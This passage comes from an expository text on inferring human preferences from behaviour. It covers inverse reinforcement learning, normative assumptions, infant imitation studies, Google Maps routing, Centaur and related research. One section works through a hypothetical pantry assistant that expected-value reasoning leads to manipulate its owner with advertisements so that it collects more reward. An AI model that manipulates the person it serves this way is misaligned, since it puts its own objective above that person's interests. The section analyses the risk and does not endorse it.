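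The second result is that reversing a pair barely changes the length of its program. The ordinary explanation of the owner's behaviour is that they want to eat fewer crisps, choose well in the shop, and give in at home. We can reverse this explanation by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner change the signs back before doing what it did before. The owner now wants to eat more crisps, chooses badly in the shop, and chooses well at home. Both explanations predict the same behaviour.

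The case against Occam's razor depends heavily on the conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the contrived ones. Under the usual rule for turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability. If the sensible explanation were the shortest of all and a contrived one needed 100 more bits, the sensible one would start out 2^100 times as probable. So a proof that contrived explanations are close to the minimum length does not show that they would be the most probable under Occam's razor.

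Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for the conjecture. First, a full account of human error is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, a sensible pair contains judgements that the policy alone does not settle, since people disagree about what is rational and may change their minds when they hear an argument. Third, thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

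A critic can accept both proofs and reject these reasons. Human behaviour is very complex, so the sensible pair could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. Against the second reason, the critic can say that a short description often contains information that the thing it describes does not. The instruction "Start at 2 and double 999 times" is far shorter than the list of 1,000 numbers it produces, yet it also states a rule, which the list does not. Against the third, the critic can point out that physics is also unfinished, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to it.

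The best defence of the conjecture concerns the second reason. We can work out from a sensible pair how large a mistake the owner makes in every situation, whereas the contrived pairs give only the trivial answer that the owner makes no mistakes or makes the same mistake every time. Unless a short program could work out the real pattern of mistakes from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the contrived ones. Nobody has found such a program, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

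The reversed pair is harder to rule out by simplicity, even if the conjecture is false. "Take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally long instructions, and changing the signs in a list of rewards barely changes its length. If one version is a few bits shorter, that may be due more to the programming language than to the person.

### Attempts to rescue the inference

One could avoid this problem by designing a language in which the symbol "0" stood for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest of all, but the designer would have to know the sensible pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a language is possible, and their proofs cover only languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code.

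Other measures of simplicity work little better. An observer could penalise running time as well as length, since the greedy pair seems slow to compute: its planner has to check every available action against the policy. But the indifferent pair avoids this penalty because it runs the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs avoid it if the planner can inspect the code of the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but not a new pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

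The argument may prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could construct contrived pairs, such as a universe that began empty and a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. If such pairs do not discredit simplicity in physics, it is unclear why they should discredit it here.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, answers with the example of two physical theories that make identical predictions. We could use either for prediction, so it makes no practical difference which is right. The choice of reward function does matter, because an assistant uses the function to decide what to do for the person. This is a real difference between physical theories and preferences, but it does not show that the sensible pair is complex.

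Another response is to look for evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens could beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

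If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this would help only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so brain data could rule out many planners only if neuroscientists had a theory of which activity represents beliefs and which represents wants.

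Speech raises the same difficulty because speaking is also an action. When an owner says "I wish I ate fewer crisps", the complete policy already includes that sentence, and the indifferent planner produces both the sentence and the eating. To treat what people say as evidence of what they want, we must assume something about the planner, namely that people usually know what they want and usually tell the truth. That assumption is often reasonable.

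### Normative assumptions

People attribute wants and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree. Nobody who watched the owner finish a large bag would suggest that they wanted to eat as little as possible and made a mistake with every mouthful. If behaviour never reveals wants, we need to explain how people make these judgements and why they often agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as the two call them, are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* calls this way of seeing people a "preference stance" and contrasts it with Dennett's intentional stance, because its aim is to find out what would satisfy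 the person, not to predict behaviour.

Agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose. A system that relied on common human judgement would be good at inferring what people want from their choices about crisps, but bad at inferring what someone wants when they give up a career to enter a monastery.

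We could try to get the missing assumptions from evolution, but that would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, and Armstrong and Mindermann say they certainly are not. The approach builds on the work of researchers who explain biases as efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. If those shortcuts worked well in the conditions our ancestors faced, we could work out the planner from those conditions.

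Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose the pantry shows advertisements that make the owner buy far more crisps. One pair that fits this behaviour describes an owner who always chooses well and wants more crisps after seeing an advertisement. Another describes an owner whose wants never change but whose planner fails after advertisements. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. By this definition, only the second pair implies that the pantry overrode the owner's reward function.

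Even an assistant that thinks the first pair very unlikely may choose to manipulate. Suppose the owner gets 10 units of reward if left alone. Advertising would reduce this to 5 by the owner's original wants, but would bring 1,000 units if the new behaviour expressed new wants. An assistant that gives new wants a probability of 1% expects 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 15 units, from advertising. This is more than 10, so it advertises. It can also choose which new behaviour to induce, and will favour wants that are easy to satisfy.

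### Naming the mistakes or learning them

In practice, researchers assume something about the planner and see how well the assumption works. Evans and colleagues specify biases in advance, such as false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They use Bayesian inference to estimate a person's wants and biases together, by comparing how probable each combination makes the observed behaviour.

Unbiased softmax choice and hyperbolic discounting both explained why the pantry's owner eats crisps on 73% of evenings. To compare them, suppose we ask the owner to order their snack a week ahead. If the unbiased owner hardly discounts over a week, they will order crisps 73% of the time. Heavier discounting at a constant rate would move this towards 50%, but never below it. For the hyperbolic owner, crisps seven days away are worth 4/8 − 4/9, or 0.06, and the apple 1/8, or 0.13, so this owner will order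 crisps 48% of the time. If the owner orders crisps 24 times out of 50, and we began with both explanations equally likely, the odds in favour of hyperbolic discounting become about 1,000 to 1.

Naming the bias gave us a test that could fail. But the odds compare only the explanations we listed. Perhaps the owner enjoys crisps more when hungry and places the order after lunch. If we leave out that explanation, the calculation may still make us very confident in the better of two wrong explanations.

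Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. One method uses tasks in which we already know what people want, such as games with a score, and assumes that people make the same mistakes elsewhere. Another starts with a planner close to softmax choice and adapts it to the behaviour. Both need some prior knowledge, as the theorem implies. The gain over assuming softmax choice was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to errors in the neural network they used in place of an exact planner.

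### When mistakes are informative

A mistake we understand can reveal more about what a person wants than perfect choices do, as the gambler's fallacy revealed a taste for blueberries. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how general this is. They used simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an estimate. An experimenter with the wrong theory of people's biases would also misread what those people say they want, and might never notice.

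Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering one part of the standard calculation of value at a time. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some looked only a few steps ahead. An observer who knew the exact bias then inferred their rewards from 30 actions. For every type of bias but one, there was at least one setting at which the observer inferred rewards better than it did from perfectly rational people. The exception was a bias that makes people respond less and less to larger gains and losses.

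They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way whatever their rewards, so the observer gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so the typical probability rose to 50%.

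The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax choice for people with other biases, the estimates were sometimes worse than those made by ignoring the behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further off. The observer concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

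An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. Assuming that people were short-sighted, without knowing how short-sighted, usually worked better than assuming softmax choice. So did assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness, when a low discount factor was mistaken for planning a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. These results are encouraging if the main bias has been correctly identified, but each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

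### Learners, poor performers and changing foresight

Three papers from 2026 replace the assumption of near-optimal behaviour with weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. What an observer can learn about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns them.

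The weaker of their two assumptions is that the viewer's average loss per film, compared with always watching the best genre, shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss after T films is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 films and 0.01 after 10,000. Under this assumption, an observer who recommends whatever the viewer watched last will lose at most one unit more than the viewer. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward function under the same assumption. A viewer who settles on thrillers, like the commuter who always takes the train, may never reveal their second choice.

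The stronger assumption is that the viewer chooses by the softmax formula, using estimates of each genre's value that become accurate over time. The viewer then keeps watching some of every genre, and the observer can infer how much they value each one from how often they watch it. To do this, the observer must know how reliably the viewer picks the better option and must fix the sum of the rewards.

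Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make an assumption about the size of people's mistakes but not their form. The analyst sets a limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best behaviour, and keeps every reward function under which no one's loss exceeds their limit.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the owner eats crisps on 73% of evenings and apples on the rest, and we assume that the owner's mistakes lose at most 0.2 per evening on average. If apples are better by x, the owner loses 0.73x, so x is at most 0.27. If crisps are better by y, the owner loses 0.27y, so y is at most 0.74. The limit excludes strong preferences in either direction, but we can't infer from it which snack the owner prefers. If a second person with the same wants and the same limit eats apples on 90% of evenings, crisps can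 be better by at most 0.22. Adding more people with the same wants can narrow the range further but can't widen it.

The people don't need to be good at the task if their knowledge covers different parts of it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues simulated travellers crossing a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each traveller knew only one. The best route under the reward function they inferred fell short by 0.389 with one traveller and by 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on softmax choice barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the travellers did most often.

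The declared limits are normative assumptions, and the method's results depend on how good they are. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. That is easier on a grid with a known destination than with a person's diet. Many reward functions also satisfy the limits, including one that gives the same reward everywhere. The method chooses the one that most separates the observed people's behaviour from some much worse behaviour, which the analyst has to supply.

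People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fit one reward function together with several planners that look different distances ahead, and let the mixture of planners vary with the situation. They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The model's most probable action matched the person's actual one 65% of the time for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

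This is a clear improvement in prediction, but it does not validate the inferred wants. A program that only copied people's actions predicted even better, at 69% and 79%. The new reward functions also resembled those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. The data don't show which set is closer to the truth.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues used questionnaires to look for outside support for their model. On the road-crossing task, inferred foresight varied less in more anxious people, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well people did the task. On the highway task, inferred foresight changed more in more impulsive people when they were close to another car. However, this measure of foresight agreed only weakly between repeated runs of the same program, so the finding needs replication. Even a firm link would support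 the model's account of people's foresight more than its account of what they want.

### How far a slightly wrong assumption can mislead

No model of human error will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate say this would be manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour always gave a mostly accurate reward function, but might be insurmountable if a slight error in the model could lead to a large error in the reward function. They derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferences fail, and they expect some departure in all but very narrow domains.

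In the retirement example, we assumed that each year of retirement was worth 1 unit and used a discount factor of 0.9, so the year of retiring had to be worth −9.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, it must be worth −19.2. Raising the workers' assumed patience by 0.05 more than doubles their apparent dread of leaving without changing the predicted behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the model of their behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For any set of observed choices and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function exceeds half of the largest possible squared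 distance between two reward functions.

Suppose people set a slider between 0 and 1. Those who like the left end usually choose points near it, but are also oddly attracted to one exact point on the right. The attraction covers such a narrow range that it hardly changes their overall behaviour. If that point is the only choice we observe, we will conclude that the person likes the right end. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to affect exactly the choices in the data.

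More hopefully, they also prove that, on average over possible data sets, the squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability. Because the limit applies to the squared error, dividing the model's error by 100 divides the limit on the distance between the inferred and true rewards by only 10.

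It also requires preferences to respond to rewards in an orderly way. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward function if the model were right, which sets aside the problem that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

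Such a guarantee can be loose, as their formula for short-sighted people shows. Suppose there are five actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.9, but we assume it is 0.95. The formula then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 100. A model that used no information about the person and gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6.

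The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad, so a program that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of the players' real habits into the program's model of how they played, the estimate improved steadily, with no sudden failures. But the program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had set the task.

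## Choosing between copying actions and inferring intentions

Inferring what someone wants from what they do requires an assumption about their mistakes, and a wrong assumption can give a wrong answer. A model builder can avoid this risk by copying the person's actions without making any claim about what they want. Copying is enough for many jobs, such as forecasting a wholesaler's demand in the usual shops at the usual prices.

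Copying a person's actions is less useful when a system has to do better than the person, because it reproduces the person's mistakes. It may also fail in conditions the person has never faced, where there are no actions to copy, and it doesn't help someone who has failed at a task. If the pantry's owner struggles with a jar and gives up, a kitchen robot that copies people will do the same. A helpful robot would open the jar, which seems to require some idea of what the owner was trying to do.

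### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Children seem to manage this by 18 months. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 40 children of that age five unfamiliar toys, one at a time. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, and another was a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it.

Ten of the children watched an adult complete an act three times with each toy, such as pulling the dumbbell apart. Another ten watched the adult try three times and fail, because a hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult did not mention failing or look disappointed. Ten more saw the adult handle the toys in other ways, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds to play with each toy.

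Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the act in 80% of trials, and those who had seen it done completed it in 76%. The rate was 20% for children who had seen the adult handle the toys in other ways, and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. Children who had seen failures were also nearly as quick as those who had seen the act done, taking 5.1 seconds on average against 4.0. But children of this age do sometimes copy literally. Nine of the ten who saw the adult handle the toys in arbitrary ways copied at least one of those movements.

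To test whether the movements alone suggested what to do, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slipped off, much as the adult's hands had. Of 30 new children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the 30 who watched the device. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions. But no child saw the device succeed, so the children may just have been less inclined to copy a machine.

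Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, offer a rival explanation in which a child could put the beads in the cylinder without thinking about the adult. The child may have learned from the demonstration what the toy can do (*emulation learning*), or the demonstration may have drawn the child's attention to the parts that matter (*stimulus enhancement*). When the adult failed, the beads touched the rim of the cylinder before they fell. In Meltzoff's comparison group, where the adult merely handled the toys, the beads landed some way off, so those children had less information about the toy as well as about the adult's intention.

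Huang and colleagues repeated the study with 40 children aged about 19 months and 40 aged about 17 months, again in groups of ten, and added two conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, so the child saw only how the toy looked before and after. In the other, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult held it still. The researchers also recorded whether the act was the first thing the child did with the toy.

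| What the children saw | Older children: within 20 seconds | Older children: first action | Younger children: within 20 seconds | Younger children: first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| The adult failing | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Only the toy before and after | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| The adult handling the toy in other ways | 25% | 12% | – | – |

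Children who watched an adult fail did not do significantly better than children in either of the new conditions. When Huang and colleagues counted only first actions, children who had seen the adult succeed did significantly better than every other group. They ask why a child who had worked out the adult's intention would do something else first.

These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion but don't refute it. With ten children in a group, a real difference could easily go undetected, and a child who knows what the adult wanted may still prefer to bang the toy on the table first. The rival explanation also has trouble accounting for the pincers result, because the pincers moved the same dumbbell along much the same path as the hands, so children should have learned nearly as much about the toy from watching them.

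The dispute matters for machines because a system can finish what a person started without inferring what the person intended. A robot trained on thousands of kitchen videos might open its owner's jar because people who hold jars usually open them. We could test whether it infers the owner's intention by watching what it does when the owner is trying to tighten the lid.

### Cloning and planning on the same journey

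*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of copying, trains a model on records of situations and the actions a person took in them, so that it predicts what the person would do in a similar situation. As Rawat and Rust note, this doesn't require assuming that the person chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to fit a reward function. A planning program then computes which actions bring the most reward.

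Suppose we have records of a driver who makes two regular trips and has two routes for each.

| Trip | Route | Minutes | Difficult turns | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Main road | 20 | 2 | 27% |
| Office | River road | 24 | 0 | 73% |
| Gym | High street | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| Gym | Back streets | 15 | 0 | 27% |

The simplest clone stores the last column. To fit a reward function, we might assume the driver chooses by the softmax formula with α equal to 1 and cares only about minutes and difficult turns. A share of 73% then means one route's reward is one unit higher. The office trips imply that two difficult turns lower the reward by one unit more than four minutes do. The gym trips imply that five minutes lower it by one unit more than one difficult turn does. Both hold only if each minute lowers the reward by 0.5 units and each difficult turn lowers it by 1.5.

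Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to the river road. The clone still picks the river road 73% of the time, because its records contain only the destination. The reward function now gives the river road −17 and the main road −13, so the planner takes the main road and predicts that the driver will do so 98% of the time. It can also plan a trip to a friend's house that the driver has never visited. On ordinary mornings, the planner always takes the river road, which is an improvement over the clone only if the driver's trips on the main road were mistakes.

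This comparison is a little unfair to cloning. A clone that also received the minutes and turns for each route as inputs could learn the same trade-off, and for a single choice between whole routes, the two methods can reduce to the same formula. They differ more when a journey consists of many small decisions, because one wrong turn can take the clone to a street the driver never used. Suppose a clone goes wrong at 1% of junctions and, in the worst case, never finds its way back. On average, it will be lost for about 37 junctions of a 100-junction journey and about 114 of a 200-junction journey. One remedy is to let the clone drive and ask the person what they would do wherever it ends up. A planner with a map can recover without this help, because it can work out a route from any street.

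The planner can fail too, because it may infer the wrong preferences. Perhaps the driver doesn't mind difficult turns and takes the river road because it passes their daughter's school. The clone would still predict the trip to the office correctly, but the planner would avoid difficult turns all over town.

### What "better" meant for Google's routes

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the world's road network. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips by Google Maps users, and reported that it improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

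Google chose to learn rewards instead of a policy mainly to save computation. The best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a policy needs a separate set of probabilities for every destination. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, that makes 3 million probabilities, but only 3,000 rewards. Google can also calculate the rewards in advance and give them to an ordinary route-finding program when somebody asks for directions. These are good reasons to use a reward function, but they would hold even if the rewards had nothing to do with what drivers want.

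*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) defines "better" as a higher percentage of trips in which the driver's route exactly matched the suggested one. The comparison system looked for the fastest route and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The match rate rose from 43% to 50% for driving worldwide, a relative gain of about 16%, and from 45% to 56% for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers in a group of test cities, a relative gain of about 24%.

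A "better" route was therefore one closer to the route people drove. Even with the new system, half of all drivers departed from the suggested route at some point. The trips also came from people who were using the app for navigation, so its suggestions probably influenced the routes they drove. A match is therefore weaker evidence of what the driver would have preferred without the app, though this influence doesn't explain why the new system did better than the old one.

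The results also give some idea of what the reward function had learned. In nine test cities, the old system matched 42.7% of drives. A reward function based on general features of roads, such as expected travel time, speed limit and surface, matched 46.3%. Adding a separate number for every road segment raised this to 50.3%, so about half of the improvement came from these segment-specific numbers.

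Some of those rewards compensated for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road, so training gave that stretch a large positive reward. This works even if drivers have no special liking for the road. But if someone corrected the map and kept the old reward, the system would overrate the road.

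Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that poor routes in the data will lead their system to learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. They also found that reward functions trained in one region did worse in others, and interpreted this as a difference in local preferences, but differences in the quality of local maps could have the same effect. Because they did not test a cloned policy, their results don't show how much of the improvement required inferring rewards. The study is strong evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can predict routes on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence about what drivers want.

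### People who do not want to be driven the way they drive

The route model recommends routes to people who will drive themselves, but someone in a self-driving car is a passenger and may want something different. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*

The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars that drove in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The defensive car, for example, stayed farther from other cars and took turns more slowly. The researchers disguised each student's own driving by changing the scenery and smoothing out the jerks that the simulator's controls had caused. The students then rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was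 to their own.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks, and on average the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But on each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to how they drove, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they took for their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

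The study is small, and its statistical test counted several choices by the same person as separate observations. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking. The preference for defensive driving was clear on only two of the tasks. On another, the students chose a somewhat more aggressive style than their own, and one complained that a car had left more room than he or she would have, even though the car was replaying that student's own driving.

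Even so, the study shows a problem that a better learning method would not solve. Copying an aggressive driver's actions produces a car that drives aggressively. Inverse reinforcement learning might correct some of the driver's slips, but the reward function it fits will still describe what people want as drivers, and these people wanted something else as passengers. Asking them whether the car should drive like them would not help either, because most would have said yes and many would then have disliked the result. Basu and colleagues conclude that designers need guidance from users beyond demonstrations.

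### The radiologist at the end of a shift

The same question arises for software that reads X-rays, except that it concerns what people know rather than what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that developers seldom have a physical fact to train the software on, since even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's judgement. Developers therefore train it to predict what a radiologist would say, hoping to capture the radiologist's expertise. But a radiologist's answers can also reflect fatigue and bias, and software that copies the answers will learn these too. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They may also forget how rare a disease is, or feel after several healthy X-rays that a diseased one is due.

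A clone can nevertheless do better than the people it copies if their mistakes are independent. If three radiologists each misread 10% of X-rays independently, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8% of X-rays (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). A model that learns from many radiologists and gives the most common diagnosis has a similar advantage. But if the radiologists all tend to overlook the same kind of tumour, the model will too.

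Tiredness is a shared error of this kind, and developers could correct for it without inferring anyone's reward function. They would record how long each radiologist had been working, train the clone with that number as an input, and then always have it predict what a radiologist would say in the first hour of a shift. This works only if the X-rays read late in a shift do not differ in some unrecorded way from those read early on. In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical software that accounted for tiredness, and they said that developers typically did not even collect the hours worked.

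The pantry's maker could try the same thing by using a clone to predict what the pantry's owner would choose in the shop, away from the open bag of crisps. This would be no harder to compute, but it would be harder to justify. We know the rested radiologist is the better judge because the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and later evidence can sometimes show which. Nothing comparable shows that the owner's choice in the shop is the correct one.

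### What an accurate predictor contains

A model can in principle copy behaviour very accurately without capturing whatever produces it, as Block's table of conversations shows. Expressing the model as a reward function doesn't show that it has captured this either, because we can do that with any predictor by taking logarithms of its probabilities. To find out what a particular model contains, we have to look inside it or test it on cases that a mere copy would get wrong.

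Centaur, the language model trained on choices from 160 experiments, is a good test case because it predicts people's choices so well. Binz and colleagues compared its internal activity with brain scans of five people reading sentences. Centaur matched the scans slightly better than Llama, the language model they had started from, with an average difference in correlation of 0.007. This suggests that training on choices did not make the model's activity less like the brain's, but it does not identify any part of Centaur that represents what a person wants.

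Critics have focused on behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts choices better than existing models but objects that nobody had subjected it to severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if the claim about it were false. Recalling digits is one such test, because people can repeat only a short list, while a language model has the whole list in its input. According to Science (2025), critics found that Centaur recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found considerable differences from people on both.

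Centaur's poor imitation of memory is weak evidence of how well it models choice because, as Binz and colleagues could point out, their data mostly concern learning and decisions. But other tests did concern choice. When researchers removed the information about the task or replaced the instructions with misleading ones, Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the specialist models. Someone who doesn't know what the buttons do can't press them to get what they want, so some of Centaur's accuracy must come from elsewhere, perhaps from regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to press the same button again. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same suspicion. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, a researcher warns that without such testing we might overlook problems that remain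 unsolved.

An accurate predictor can still help us find an explanation. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people chose, and it proposed that they picked the product with more positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. But it scored 181.7 on a standard measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed part of the pattern in people's choices.

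The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new model that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it is easy to see what it implies about how people weigh experts. The researchers used Centaur's accuracy to measure how much the rule left unexplained, but they came up with the explanation themselves.

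### Predicting actions and naming desires

A more direct approach is to ask a language model what a person wants and compare the answer with its predictions of what the person will do. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In their scenario, a character called John stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what John liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there. They asked the model to predict which container he would go to and, separately, to infer what he liked from where he went.

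If a model uses one account of how desires lead to actions, the actions it predicts from each desire determine what it should infer about desires from actions. Suppose John believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. A model might give him a 95% chance of walking to the basket if he likes only oranges, 10% if he likes both and 5% if he likes only apples. If all three tastes are equally likely to begin with and he walks to the basket, the chance that he likes only oranges should be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 86%. A model can pass this test without agreeing with people, as long as it uses the same assumptions to predict actions and to infer desires.

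GPT-4o did not pass. Its answers about what John liked and believed did not correlate positively with the answers its own predictions implied. In a logically equivalent story about a man choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 when the model had to infer both together. Its predictions and inferences were also inconsistent between the two stories.

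The model did better on a more lenient test, in which Muchovej and colleagues checked whether it would predict the original action from the desires or beliefs it had inferred. In the film story, it did so 81% to 89% of the time. But there were only two possible actions, so even random answers would often have passed.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be more coherent. The correlation of 0.57 also shows that its answers about desires were sometimes related to its predictions. But a company that asked such a model what its customers want could not justify the answer by citing how well the model predicts what they buy. It would first have to check that the model's answers about desires agree with its predictions. GPT-4o behaved differently for fruit and films, which suggests checking each kind of decision separately.

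## Testing a preference claim outside the data it was fitted to

A reward function can fit every recorded choice and still be wrong about what the person wants, so a test has to use situations that the records don't cover. A tester can change the person's circumstances, change something that shouldn't matter to them, correct a false belief, or give them time to think. The tester should write down the model's prediction before seeing what the person does. Otherwise, the tester could adjust the planner afterwards to make any reward function fit the result.

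### Changing the circumstances

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic argument for this test, now called the *Lucas critique*, in 1976. Economists at the time often forecast the effects of government policies from statistical regularities in past data. Lucas pointed out that people choose partly according to what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, their decision rules change too, and the old regularities may disappear.

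Suppose unemployment is 6% when prices rise as fast as people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people have always expected 2% inflation, the records will perfectly fit the rule that unemployment equals 7% minus half the inflation rate. A government that relies on this rule may choose 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 4%. This works at first, but unemployment returns to 6% once people expect 6% inflation.

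The usual remedy is to model what people want and expect, then predict their new behaviour from that, but this doesn't guarantee a more reliable model. The Federal Reserve economists Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable over time than simpler ones based on past behaviour.

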